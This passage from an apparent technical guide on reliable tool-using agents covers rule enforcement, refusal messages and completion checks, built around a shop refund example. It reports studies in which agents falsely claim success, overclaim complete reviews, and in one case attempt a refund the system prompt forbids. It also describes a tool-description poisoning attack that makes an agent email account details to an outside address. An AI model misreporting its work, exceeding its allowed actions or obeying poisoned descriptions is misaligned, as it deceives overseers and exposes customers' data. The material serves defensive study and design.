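where T(t) is the tool that the agent calls at step t. The condition on the output matters, because without it a failed look-up would count as having read the rules. The third rule has a similar weakness. It counts a refund attempt that paid nothing, and Agent-C does not accept a condition on outputs in a Seq rule. For such cases, a rule can call a read-only function that queries the shop's own records.

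With an open-weight model, Agent-C enforces the rules while the model is writing the call:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, Agent-C discards that argument and the model writes it again.
3. When the call is complete, Agent-C fetches any records that the rules refer to.
4. It adds the call to the record of the run and passes both the record and the rules to Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together.
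5. If they can, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool's name and has the model choose again.
6. After a set number of attempts, Agent-C gives up and puts an error message with the possible reasons into the context.

Step 4 requires only that some continuation of the run would satisfy every rule. An After rule therefore allows the agent to open a file, since the agent can still close it. When the model stops calling tools, Agent-C checks whether the run may end there and reports an error if an obligation remains.

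Commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities that this method needs. With their models, Agent-C waits for the whole call, checks it in the same way and, if it fails, sends the entire prompt again. This gives the same guarantee but uses more tokens. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, going back within the call used up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than prompting again, and the task completion rate was 3 to 6 percentage points higher.

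Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench. With Agent-C, every agent followed the rules in every run. The table shows how often the agents followed the rules without it, and how many tasks they completed while following the rules.

| Model | Tasks | Runs that followed the rules, without Agent-C | Completed, without Agent-C | Completed, with Agent-C |
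|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

They also wrote 34 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. In one, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to PayPal, which the system prompt prohibits. Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund anyway. On the 17 retail tasks of this kind, Agent-C reduced the share of runs in which the model completed the harmful action from 29% to zero for Sonnet and from 4% to zero for GPT-5.

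The 100% figure is the share of runs that followed the rules Kamath and colleagues wrote, which are the same rules Agent-C enforces. It therefore confirms that the software works, but not that the rules match the company's policy. In the PayPal case, the policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The printed rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card" and does not itself check whose card it is.

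Some airline and retail actions also require the customer's explicit consent, which the researchers had the agent record with a tool called action_confirmed. Because the agent calls this tool itself, the record proves only that the agent reported a confirmation. The shop's table avoids this weakness because approval comes directly from a member of staff.

The gains in completed tasks are solid for the small models and modest for the large ones. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a run as a failure if it completed the task but broke a rule. AgentSpec, an earlier and simpler system that also applies written rules to each call, completed 38.7% of the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, slightly more than Agent-C, but followed the rules in only 79% of runs. Agent-C also took 44% longer per ordinary task than an agent with no enforcement.

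Formal-LLM (2024), an early version of this approach, described valid plans as an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. As the model wrote a plan, it could choose only among the moves permitted from its current state. The refund table is also an automaton. Agent-C's rules go further by comparing values from different calls and checking records that change during the run.

Agent-C assumes that nobody else changes those records between the check and the call. That holds in a benchmark, but the shop's staff may refund an item while the agent is working on the same case, so the refund tool still has to check for an earlier refund when it pays.

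### How enforcement goes wrong

Rules that are each sensible can together leave the agent with no way forward. Suppose the shop removed hand_to_person from the state Payment unconfirmed. After a dropped connection, the agent could not pay again, tell the customer that the refund had gone through, or ask anyone for help. With ten states, a developer can trace every route to its end by hand, and a short program can do this for larger tables.

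Agent-C's check does not rule out such dead ends. The solver only establishes that some later sequence of calls could satisfy the rules. That sequence may depend on a look-up returning exactly what the rules need, even though the order may not exist in the real shop.

Required mode can also cause a dead end. If the list contains only `find_order` and `get_refund_rules`, the model has no action for getting a missing order number from the user and will probably invent the number. The table therefore includes `question` in every state where the agent might lack information.

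A second failure is that the model repeats a refused call, as in the airline task where the same gate kept refusing an agent. The dispatcher's decision depends only on the call and on s, so an identical call will get the same refusal until s changes. After the second identical refusal, the harness can take the tool off the allowed list or pass the case to a person, without waiting for the general limit on calls.

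Rules also block cases that their author would have allowed. Suppose a woman receives a teapot as a gift, finds it cracked and writes to the shop from her own account. The order belongs to the friend who bought it, so the dispatcher blocks the lookup. The shop should keep the rule because it protects other customers' data, but it should make sure that the agent's next step in such cases is hand_to_person. A rule of one refund per order would be worse, because a customer with two broken items would get a refund for only one. The table avoids this by tracking each item separately.

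Developers can have a language model write the rules, with mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added some unnecessary checks when it translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, but with Qwen3-8B as the agent, those rules gave the same scores as the handwritten ones. In *NOMOS*, the translation produced the rule that blocked every tool.

### What a refusal should tell the model

The guard that hurui200320 proposed returns the message "Tool 'X' is not available." That is enough for run_python, since no later event will make it available. It would not be enough for a refund attempted one step too early, because the model might tell the customer that refunds are impossible.

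A more useful refusal for that case would be:

```
{
  "error": "rules_not_read",
  "refused": "issue_refund for item 4417-1",
  "effect": "No money was paid.",
  "reason": "This run has not read the refund rules
             for the reason 'damaged'.",
  "next": "Call get_refund_rules with reason 'damaged'.
           If the rules cover the item, repeat this call."
}
```

The message identifies the call because a response may have contained several. It also gives the effect, so that the model has no reason to report a payment. However, agents in the test by Sadon and colleagues sometimes made false claims even after an error of this kind. A program can fill in the reason and the next step from the missing condition in A(s).

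The error code also has to match the tool's definition, where not_allowed means that the model should not repeat the call. A temporary refusal therefore needs a separate code.

If the agent can't satisfy the condition with any call, the message should give it another step to take. For an expensive item, that step would be "Call hand_to_person to request approval." The message need not include the $100 limit. The model may repeat anything in its context, and a customer who learns the limit can keep each claim just below it.

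### Injected instructions and poisoned descriptions

The dispatcher does not need to know why the model made a bad call. The result is the same whether the model misread an order number or followed an instruction in the customer's message to pay $500 to another card, because issue_refund has no argument for an amount or a card, and A(s) includes a refund for an item the rules exclude only if a staff member has approved it.

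This limits the damage but does not eliminate it. A customer can claim that an intact teapot is cracked, and the agent can then issue a refund that satisfies every rule. Injected text could also lead the model to read the rules for each reason in turn until it finds one that covers the item. If a customer has 20 recent items at $90 each, the table permits $1,800 in refunds without anyone seeing them. The shop can lower that figure by adding a limit on each customer's total refunds to the condition for issue_refund.

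An agent can misuse a predefined tool if the tool is harmful in the wrong circumstances. Abdelwahab overlooks this in a post about Railway's own server for AI tools, claiming that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server offers only predefined tools.

Tool definitions can themselves contain instructions that lead to misuse. Shi and colleagues studied an attack in which an attacker alters the description of a minor tool so that the model misuses an important one. In their example, a bank's agent has a tool for backing up account information. The attacker adds an instruction to that tool's description, telling the model to email the account details to an outside address before any transfer. The model obeys by calling the ordinary email tool and never needs to call the backup tool. Every call has a declared name and valid arguments.

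They tested the attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 76 tools, by altering the descriptions of about 40% of the tools in each subject area, choosing ones that agents rarely use. The attack still succeeded fairly often against five existing defences, including a warning in the system prompt and a filter that removes irrelevant tools. The agents usually completed the user's task as well, so the user would have seen little sign of trouble. The planner was GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and newer ones may resist the attack better.

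Scanning tool descriptions for references to other tools is a poor solution because many such references are legitimate. For example, the shop's own description of issue_refund mentions get_refund_rules and hand_to_person, so a strict scanner would remove that description.

Shi and colleagues propose isolated planning instead. Before a call runs, their system checks whether it fits the user's request and whether its arguments come from that request or from earlier results. If the call fails either check, the requested tool isn't necessarily malicious, since another tool's description may have influenced the planner. The system therefore moves the requested tool to a separate list and runs the planner twice for the next step, once with each list of descriptions. This separates the email tool from the poisoned description. Each list also includes an option to answer that no tool is suitable.

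In their tests, the method reduced the attack's success rate to a negligible level and used about 50% more tokens than running with no defence. It keeps all tools available, but depends on the check detecting the first suspicious call.

The shop wrote its own five definitions, so its risk from this attack is low until it adds tools from a courier or another supplier. It should then read each description, keep its own copy and send that copy to the model, so that the supplier cannot change the text unnoticed. A poisoned description might still lead the agent to try to pass on a customer's order details. But send_message can deliver them only to the customer who is logged in, because it has no argument for an address and the shop's code sets the recipient.

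## Defining and checking completion

The dispatcher can refuse a wrong payment but can't make the agent issue the right one. Even with every rule in the refund table enforced, the agent in the bad run could have read the order, paid nothing and ended with a tidy summary, and the harness would have closed the case. The shop therefore has to define what counts as a finished refund and check for it independently of the agent.

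### How often agents report work they have not done

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false successes in 9,876 runs from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, handled airline, retail and telecom requests. A program compared the final state of each run with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its last message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and no admission such as "I cannot".

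False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, or about one in ten of all runs there, but only 3% of failures in telecom. The simulated telecom customer can check the state of the service independently, which may discourage false claims. The comparison can't establish that as the cause, because telecom was the only domain with such a customer, had just 15 false successes, and differs from the other domains in additional ways.

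The share also varied between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to give reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

These labels were assigned by matching phrases in the text, and 21% of the failures matched both sets of phrases or neither. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 labelled failures. Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, using a measure that does not depend on wording. Some AppWorld agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they stop. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had recorded a success. These runs came from older models such as GPT-4o, and from only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never recorded a failure.

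Newer models also make false claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files, for example in a security audit. Every collection fit in the model's context. A program counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%.

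The researchers had planted defects in the files. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58% of them, compared with 32% in runs where it had opened every file. Making the agents delegate parts of the review to subagents led to more complete reviews, but most of the incomplete ones were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates do not apply to agents in general.

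In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate collection of 339 such claims, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real work. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong place, so the request the developer wanted updated had not changed.

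In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done. The agent had inaccurately reported its own work in 22.58% of them. That share grew over time, although developers' objections became less frequent overall.

A false claim can also lead to further actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a reservation page without taking the snapshot that would have shown it. The agent then created two real calendar events from the supposed reservation. If the shop's accounting software read the refund agent's summaries, it could record $32.30 that nobody had paid.

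### Turning a request into criteria

A completion criterion needs a condition on the state of the world, a check, and a source of evidence that the agent can't simply write itself. Anthropic suggests testing the wording of evaluation tasks by asking whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and the same test works for completion criteria. The experts could disagree about whether an agent has met the criterion "resolve the complaint", but they would agree on whether the payment provider lists a refund for item 4417-1.

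| Condition | Check | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A refund exists | The provider lists a successful refund for the item | Payment provider |
| The amount is right | The refund equals the item's price times the share that the rules give back | Payment provider, order, refund rules |
| The shop paid only once | The provider lists exactly one refund for the item | Payment provider |
| The customer knows | A refund_sent notice with the same amount reached the customer after the payment | Message log |

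For an item x, let R(x) be the set of successful refunds and M(x) the set of delivered refund_sent notices. The refund is done exactly when there is a refund ρ such that

R(x) = {ρ} ∧ amount(ρ) = price(x) · share(x) ∧ ∃m ∈ M(x) : amount(m) = amount(ρ) ∧ time(m) > time(ρ)

The first part requires that R(x) contain one refund and no more. In the bad run R(x) was empty, so the condition fails.

"Exactly one" matters because a payment can go through even when the tool reports an error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies such cases, where an agent that simply retries may repeat the action. The remedy it tests is to check before any retry whether the intended result already exists. The shop can use the same query on R(x) for this check and the final one.

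The check on the amount should read the price from the order, because a bug in issue_refund would also appear in the tool's own result. *RegenHarness* (2026) applies the same principle to robots. Where possible, its verifier uses sources independent of the component that acted, and it never relies only on that component's "done" signal.

The completion check also needs to allow for delays. If the shop holds each refund for an hour before sending it, the provider has no record of it when the conversation ends. The shop would then accept a queued refund for the time being and check the provider's records later.

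Criteria can be too narrow. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. At the shop, a customer may ask for a refund and then settle for a new teapot, so replacements need their own criteria. Criteria can also be too broad. These four would accept a correct refund even if the agent took a forbidden step to reach it, so the dispatcher has to block such steps.

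Checking which criteria apply is the hardest part. Suppose the customer reports a cracked teapot and a broken mug, and the agent overlooks the mug. All four conditions then hold for the teapot, and the case closes with half the request undone. The shop can reduce this risk by having the agent list the items at the start and ask the customer whether the list is complete. The harness saves the confirmed list so that the agent can't shorten it later.

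### Four ways for a run to end

If an agent can end a run only by reporting success, then when it cannot succeed it must either make a false report or keep running. The shop should therefore define other ways to end a run and the evidence required for each.

| Ending | Evidence | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Done | All the completion criteria hold | Closes the case |
| Impossible | The rules exclude the item, and the customer has received a refund_refused notice | Closes the case and records the rule |
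| Needs a person | hand_to_person has created a case for staff | Keeps the request open and tells the customer that staff will deal with it |
| Out of budget | The run has reached its limit on calls, time or money | Stops the agent and gives staff a list of met and unmet conditions |

A result of "impossible" needs evidence because the model could otherwise use it to avoid difficult cases. Code can confirm that the refund rules exclude the item. That is safer than relying on the model to notice, which the models in the planning test rarely did. A tool that keeps failing doesn't make a refund impossible, so those cases should go to a person.

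"Needs a person" has to be separate from "done" because models confuse the two. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) removed a tool the agent needed for an unfinished step and assigned the step to another system. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the step remained undone. They made both changes together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. An agent that has passed a refund to staff could tell the customer that the refund is complete, so the shop's code should write the message to the customer.

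A question to the customer only pauses the run. If the customer doesn't reply within, say, a week, the harness can close the case as unanswered and start a new run when the customer writes again.

### A finish tool that checks the evidence

A finish tool turns the end of a run into a tool call, which the dispatcher can refuse. The shop's version could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "finish",
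  "description": "Asks to close the case. Code checks the shop's
    records. If a condition is unmet, the case stays open and the
    result lists what is missing.
    Use 'impossible' only if the refund rules exclude the item.
    If a person has to decide, call hand_to_person instead.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "ending": {"type": "string", "enum": ["done", "impossible"]},
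      "refund_ids": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"},
        "description": "The refund_id of every refund in this case.
          Empty if the ending is 'impossible'."}
    },
    "required": ["ending", "refund_ids"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The agent provides refund numbers as evidence. Code looks them up, so an invented number fails at once. The tool doesn't take the list of items as an argument because the harness already has the list that the customer confirmed.

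When the model calls finish, the harness does the following:

1. It fetches the order, the refund rules, the provider's refunds and the message log.
2. It tests every condition for every item on the list.
3. If all of them hold, it closes the case and ends the loop.
4. If any fails, it returns the unmet conditions to the model, and the loop continues.

At the end of the bad run, with the dispatcher having blocked the false refund notice, the model would receive:

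```
{
  "accepted": false,
  "unmet": [
    {"condition": "refund_exists",
     "found": "The provider has no refund for item 4417-1.",
     "next": "Call get_refund_rules. If the rules cover the
              item, call issue_refund."},
    {"condition": "customer_told",
     "found": "No refund_sent notice for item 4417-1.",
     "next": "Send the notice after the refund."}
  ],
  "attempts_left": 2
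}
```

The completion gate in *ElephantBroker* (2026) is similarly specific and gives the agent messages such as "Step 3 requires a deployment receipt, not yet provided".

In the good run, the finish tool adds no request, because the model calls it in the fifth response instead of writing a closing line. The harness should also save the agent's claim separately from the result of the check. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a robot benchmark, where a "done" call records the agent's judgement and a hidden program decides whether the task succeeded. With both records, the shop can count the runs in which the agent claimed success but the check failed.

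Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a more general version on questions about data. The agent submits a certificate C, which gives each answer, the records it came from and the calculation that produced it. A program compares C with the log of tool results, E, and with requirements R that the agent can't change:

V(C, E, R) ∈ {complete, continue}

The program returns "complete" only if every required answer is present, every cited record exists and concerns the right subject and period, and repeating the calculation gives the same value. To finish the earlier invoice task, the agent would have to cite all 200 invoices, and the program would add them up again.

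In Liu's 66 runs that started from an unfinished task, none stopped too early with the certificate check, while 40 did with an existing controller that had looser rules. Agents could still finish with the check, which led to 97 properly supported completions in 132 runs across finished and unfinished starting points, compared with 92 for the controller. The check added about one model decision, 4,653 tokens and a quarter of a cent to each run.

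The result of zero early stops needs some caution because Liu generated the tasks and deliberately introduced mistakes, most of which the checks were built to catch. A certificate also shows only that the answer follows from the log. A bad answer passes if the requirements leave something out or the log is wrong.

Checks on single actions don't replace a final check of the whole task. At the shop, every call can succeed without the mug being refunded. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra control robots. Claude Opus 5.5 declared success at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9% of its own. In a smaller test, the researchers added a check after each grasp and placement. This lowered the share of failures with a false claim of success from 87.5% to 81.2% but didn't change the success rate.

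How much a final check helps depends on the agent. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) reports that checking the result reduced incorrect final claims by about 28 percentage points over 144 matched pairs of runs. But a GPT-based agent gained nothing, because it already avoided the claims that the check was meant to correct.

The model may also fail to call finish. Wang and colleagues compared runs that ended when the model wrote a completion marker with runs that ended when it stopped calling tools. The task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower in the runs that required a marker, and 22.7% of those runs stopped because the marker was missing. The models in the two groups had different instructions, so the missing markers may not explain the whole gap. The shop can avoid the problem by running the same checks whenever the model replies in plain text and returning any unmet conditions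 to the model.

### Tasks with no exact test

Many requirements for a report have exact tests, and the developer can separate these from the rest, even though no database records whether the report is good. Suppose the shop asks an agent to read 40 complaints about teapots, decide which describe a real defect, and write a summary for the manufacturer.

| Requirement | Check | Checker |
|---|---|---|
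| The agent read every complaint | The text of all 40 appears in its tool results | Code |
| The report covers every complaint | Each complaint number appears once in the list of verdicts | Code |
| The totals are right | The numbers in the summary match the list | Code |
| Every defect has a source | The quoted words occur in the complaint | Code |
| The source supports the verdict | The quoted words describe a defect | Second model |
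| The judgement is sound | Ten complaints, classified again without seeing the agent's verdicts | Person |

Anthropic recommends a similar mix for research agents. Groundedness checks test whether the retrieved sources support each claim, coverage checks list the facts a good answer must include, and source checks test whether the agent consulted authoritative sources or just the first ones it found.

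A coverage check is simple and catches a serious fault. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported 83% of the planted defects when the relevant lines had appeared in their context, but 2% when any of those lines were missing. Checking only that the agent opened every file is not enough, because 17.8% of the runs that did so read less than half of the lines. For the complaints, code should check that the full text of each one appeared in the agent's context.

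Only a model or a person can check other requirements, such as those that depend on taste. If the agent writes a product description for a new teapot, code can compare the stated capacity with the product database, but it can't judge whether the text makes anyone want the teapot.

*Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checkers for agent tasks, has two rules for such mixtures. If the final state can show whether a requirement holds, the checker decides by comparing the two, and nothing in the conversation may overturn the result. If no available evidence can show whether it holds, the checker skips the requirement and does not invent a substitute. Without the second rule, a developer may measure the length of a description because its appeal is hard to measure. The shop should list the skipped requirements as unchecked, so that nobody mistakes a passed checklist for a full review.

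The agent's final report should be just as precise. Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim of completion state what the agent checked, under which conditions, and what remains unverified. For the complaints, the agent could write, "I read all 40 complaints. Twelve describe cracks on arrival. Two refer to photographs that were not available."

### Choosing a checker

Many developers ask a second model to read the trajectory and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested how well this works for false success, using a measure called AUROC. The judge gives every run a suspicion score s. If F is a randomly chosen false success and T a randomly chosen true one, then, leaving ties aside,

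AUROC = Pr(s(F) > s(T))

Advani tried five models as judges with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on τ²-bench. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success, but false successes also contain that language.

A simple classifier did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It learned from labelled runs which words and word pairs are typical of false successes. On AppWorld, a classifier that used only the sequence of calls scored 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54.

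Such a classifier can help staff choose which runs to review. Suppose 1,000 runs that end without an admitted failure contain 70 false successes, roughly the proportion in Advani's data. If staff reviewed the 100 most suspicious runs, they would find about 50 of the 70. Using the best judge instead, they would find about nine. But the classifier learns how false successes usually look and doesn't check whether a refund exists. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the score to around 0.8.

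Advani's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models with better instructions probably do better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra coding agents' reports of their work, along with records of that work. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them and was right about 79% of the claims it flagged. They then had it compare each claim in the report with the records and look for the kinds of error they had identified earlier. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims and was right about 91% of those it flagged. These figures can't be compared directly with Advani's because the task and the measure were different.

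The information given to the second model also matters. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh model only the last images the robot agent had already received, and it recognised 70% of Claude's false claims and 81% of GPT-6 Astra's. The agents had usually declared success without taking another look. *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, also limits what its checker receives. The checker gets the task and access to the machine, but never the agent's messages or its reasons for finishing, so the agent's account can't influence the result. It also rejects evidence that exists only in a file the agent made for itself.

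Tests, the usual way to check software, are more objective but can fail to check what the request was for. In the case from Yang and colleagues, 225 tests did pass, but none of them checked where the agent had delivered its changes. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system of six model roles that turns an agent's claims into checks the system can run. On 445 runs of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the system was more accurate than the strongest model judge in the comparison. In one case, the benchmark had accepted a program that broke a condition stated in the task, and the system produced a counterexample.

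| Checker | Cost per run | Best use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that reads the state | A few database queries | Exact conditions, on every run | Misses whatever its author left out, and rejects unusual but valid results |
| Tests | Seconds to minutes of computing | Software with defined behaviour | The tests pass but don't cover what the user asked for |
| Trained classifier | About a millisecond | Choosing runs for review | Many false alarms, and poor results in a new domain |
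| Second model | About four seconds in Advani's test, and more for a thorough check | Questions of meaning | Accepts confident wording, and may change its verdict between runs |
| Person | Minutes of paid time | Hard judgements, and checking the other checkers | Too slow and expensive for every run |

Code should decide every refund case, since all four conditions are exact. A second model could read only the customer's messages and the confirmed list of items, and flag any request missing from the list, such as the mug. Staff could review the flagged cases and a small random sample of closed ones, because the sample can reveal mistakes that no automatic check covers.

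### Stopping too early and never stopping

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines two opposite errors. In a premature termination, the agent stops before meeting the required conditions. In a termination miss, it continues to reason or call tools after giving its final answer. Reducing one error can increase the other. Liu points out that a rule that always told the agent to continue would never allow an early stop, but would be useless. In Liu's test, a model that judged the whole record made both errors, letting 18 of 66 unfinished runs stop and refusing to let 21 of 66 finished runs stop.

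Wang and colleagues also found both errors when they had models state the current stage of a τ²-bench task in each message to the customer. In a separate telecom run without a simulated customer, an agent declared the task done with a connection of 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. GPT-6 Astra tended to make the opposite error. Apart from a formatting error, it always named the right stage while work was under way, but after the task was complete it did so in only 48% of its messages and reported in the rest that work remained. It may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer had confirmed the solution, so the figure doesn't prove that it would have continued working.

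The two errors leave different signs:

| Where to look | Stopping too early | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Only look-ups before a claim of success, or required items left unread | Further look-ups or repeated notices after all the conditions hold |
| Shop's records | At least one unmet condition | All conditions met, or a second refund |
| End of the run | A confident closing message | The call budget runs out |
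| Customer's experience | The promised money never arrives | Several messages about the same refund |

Advani found the first pattern in AppWorld, where the agent in a typical false success made a series of look-ups and then reported completion. On the easiest tasks, it made an average of 23 calls in these runs, compared with 37 in runs where it reported failure.

The finish tool deals with early stops. To keep the model from continuing after the task is complete, the harness can run the completion check itself after each payment and each notice, and end the run as soon as every condition holds. In the good run, that would save the fifth request, or s + 4d tokens in the earlier notation. If the customer writes again, the harness starts a new run.

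A condition that the agent can't meet will also keep it running. If the customer's email address no longer works, the refund_sent notice never arrives, and finish rejects every call. StateAct sends its agent back at most three times. The shop can set a similar limit and then pass the case to staff, with a note that the refund has already gone through, so nobody pays it again.

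## Limiting repeated and unnecessary calls

An agent can meet every completion criterion and still make twelve calls where four would have been enough. The limit on rejected finish calls doesn't prevent this, because it applies only once the agent tries to close the case. The harness has to detect unnecessary calls earlier, while the agent is still looking things up.

### What an extra call costs

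The formula for the bad run's token cost can also be written in calls instead of requests. Let c be the starting context in tokens, and r the number of tokens that each call and its result add. A run of k calls makes k + 1 requests and, before any caching discount, bills

(k + 1)c + rk(k + 1)/2

input tokens. With c = 4,000 and r = 1,500, four calls bill 35,000 tokens and twelve bill 169,000, so three times as many calls cost nearly five times as much.

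Removing one call from a run of k calls saves c + rk tokens, which is 10,000 in the four-call run and 22,000 in the twelve-call run. If results differ in length, the saving also depends on which call is removed, because the result of call j is included in k − j + 1 later requests. In the twelve-call run, an unneeded page of 10,000 tokens adds 120,000 tokens if the agent fetches it first and 10,000 if it fetches it last.

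In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and calculations. For each question, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made 8.3 calls, wrote 1,900 tokens and received 13,100 tokens of results, but processed 104,400 tokens of input. Caching makes the repeated input cheaper, but it doesn't shorten the customer's wait for thirteen responses instead of five or reduce what a paid search service charges for each call.

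### How many calls are removable

Ye and colleagues also had a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, examine 221 GAIA trajectories from two sizes of Qwen3.5. It marked a call as removable if the agent could have left it out, or merged it with a neighbouring call, without losing evidence for the answer. At least one removable call appeared in 82.8% of the trajectories, and 68.0% of all calls were removable. The larger model did only slightly better, with removable calls in 80% of its trajectories compared with 86% for the smaller one.

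There were three kinds of waste, and a trajectory could contain more than one. The percentages in the table are out of the 183 trajectories with a removable call.

| Form | What the agent does | Share of trajectories | Wrong answers in those trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that add nothing | Searches off the topic, confirms a fact again, or splits one look-up into several | 91% | 42% |
| Repeated calls | Makes nearly the same call and gets nearly the same result | 63% | 68% |
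| Evidence gaps | Receives a useful clue, ignores it and searches elsewhere | 42% | 74% |

An evidence gap is hard to detect because no single call causes it. In one run, six searches returned a link to a World Bank table with the figures the agent needed, but the agent never opened it. Only 5 of its 20 calls advanced the task, and it reached its call limit without giving an answer.

A hard question can lead to both wasted calls and wrong answers, so the error rates do not prove that waste causes errors. The judge also assessed calls in hindsight, when a search that found nothing looks removable even if it was a sensible attempt. The labels for repeated calls are more reliable. In a separate set of 7,964 calls, a mechanical test flagged 1,307 as near-duplicates, and the judge considered 99.8% of those removable. Ye and colleagues report no comparison with human reviewers.

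An agent has more opportunity to make repeated or unnecessary calls when doing open-ended research than when processing a refund. Coding agents also repeat scripts and test runs, which Hu and colleagues counted.

### Calls the model could have done without

Sometimes a call is unnecessary because the model can already answer. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran seven models on the same questions without a tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a free choice. The usefulness of the tool for a question x is then

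Δ(x) = score with the tool − score without it

One task was to describe 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, with web search as the tool. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched for 32% of the subjects and still scored 0.85. If it had searched only where Δ(x) was positive, it would have searched for 39% and scored 0.94. So it made roughly the right number of searches, but for the wrong subjects. The 0.94 is partly luck, because it is calculated from the better of two attempts at each description.

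A needless search can also make an answer worse. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, described 150 of the 500 subjects well without searching. When it had to search, 48 of those descriptions became less accurate, while 154 of the other 350 improved.

The refund agent has no such choice about its look-ups, because a model can't correctly report what order 4417 contained without looking it up. The problem would arise if the shop also gave the agent web search or a calculator, and the simplest remedy is to leave out any tool that refunds don't need.

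### Searching on after useless results

An agent may also keep using a tool that has stopped helping. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave models questions answerable by combining two of ten paragraphs. The models had a search tool and eight actions per question. In one condition the tool was broken and always returned a paragraph from another question.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The models called 97% to 100% of the broken tool's results useless, but most of the models kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it got 114 right.

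A model that stops late could simply be running out of time. To separate that from stopping because of the evidence, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step t:

Δₜ = Pr(answer | every result so far judged useless) − Pr(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful)

The score is zero for an agent that decides when to stop based only on elapsed time, and positive for one that responds to a growing run of useless results. The four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02, averaged over steps.

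Several changes to the prompt failed to fix this:

- **Stating the budget.** On the broken tool, the smaller models gave most of their answers on the last permitted action. When the budget rose from 8 actions to 16, they moved their answers to the sixteenth, made about twice as many calls and gained nothing.
- **Stating a stopping rule.** Two of the four open models followed it in part.
- **Showing a running count of useless results.** The three models tested did not stop on the count.

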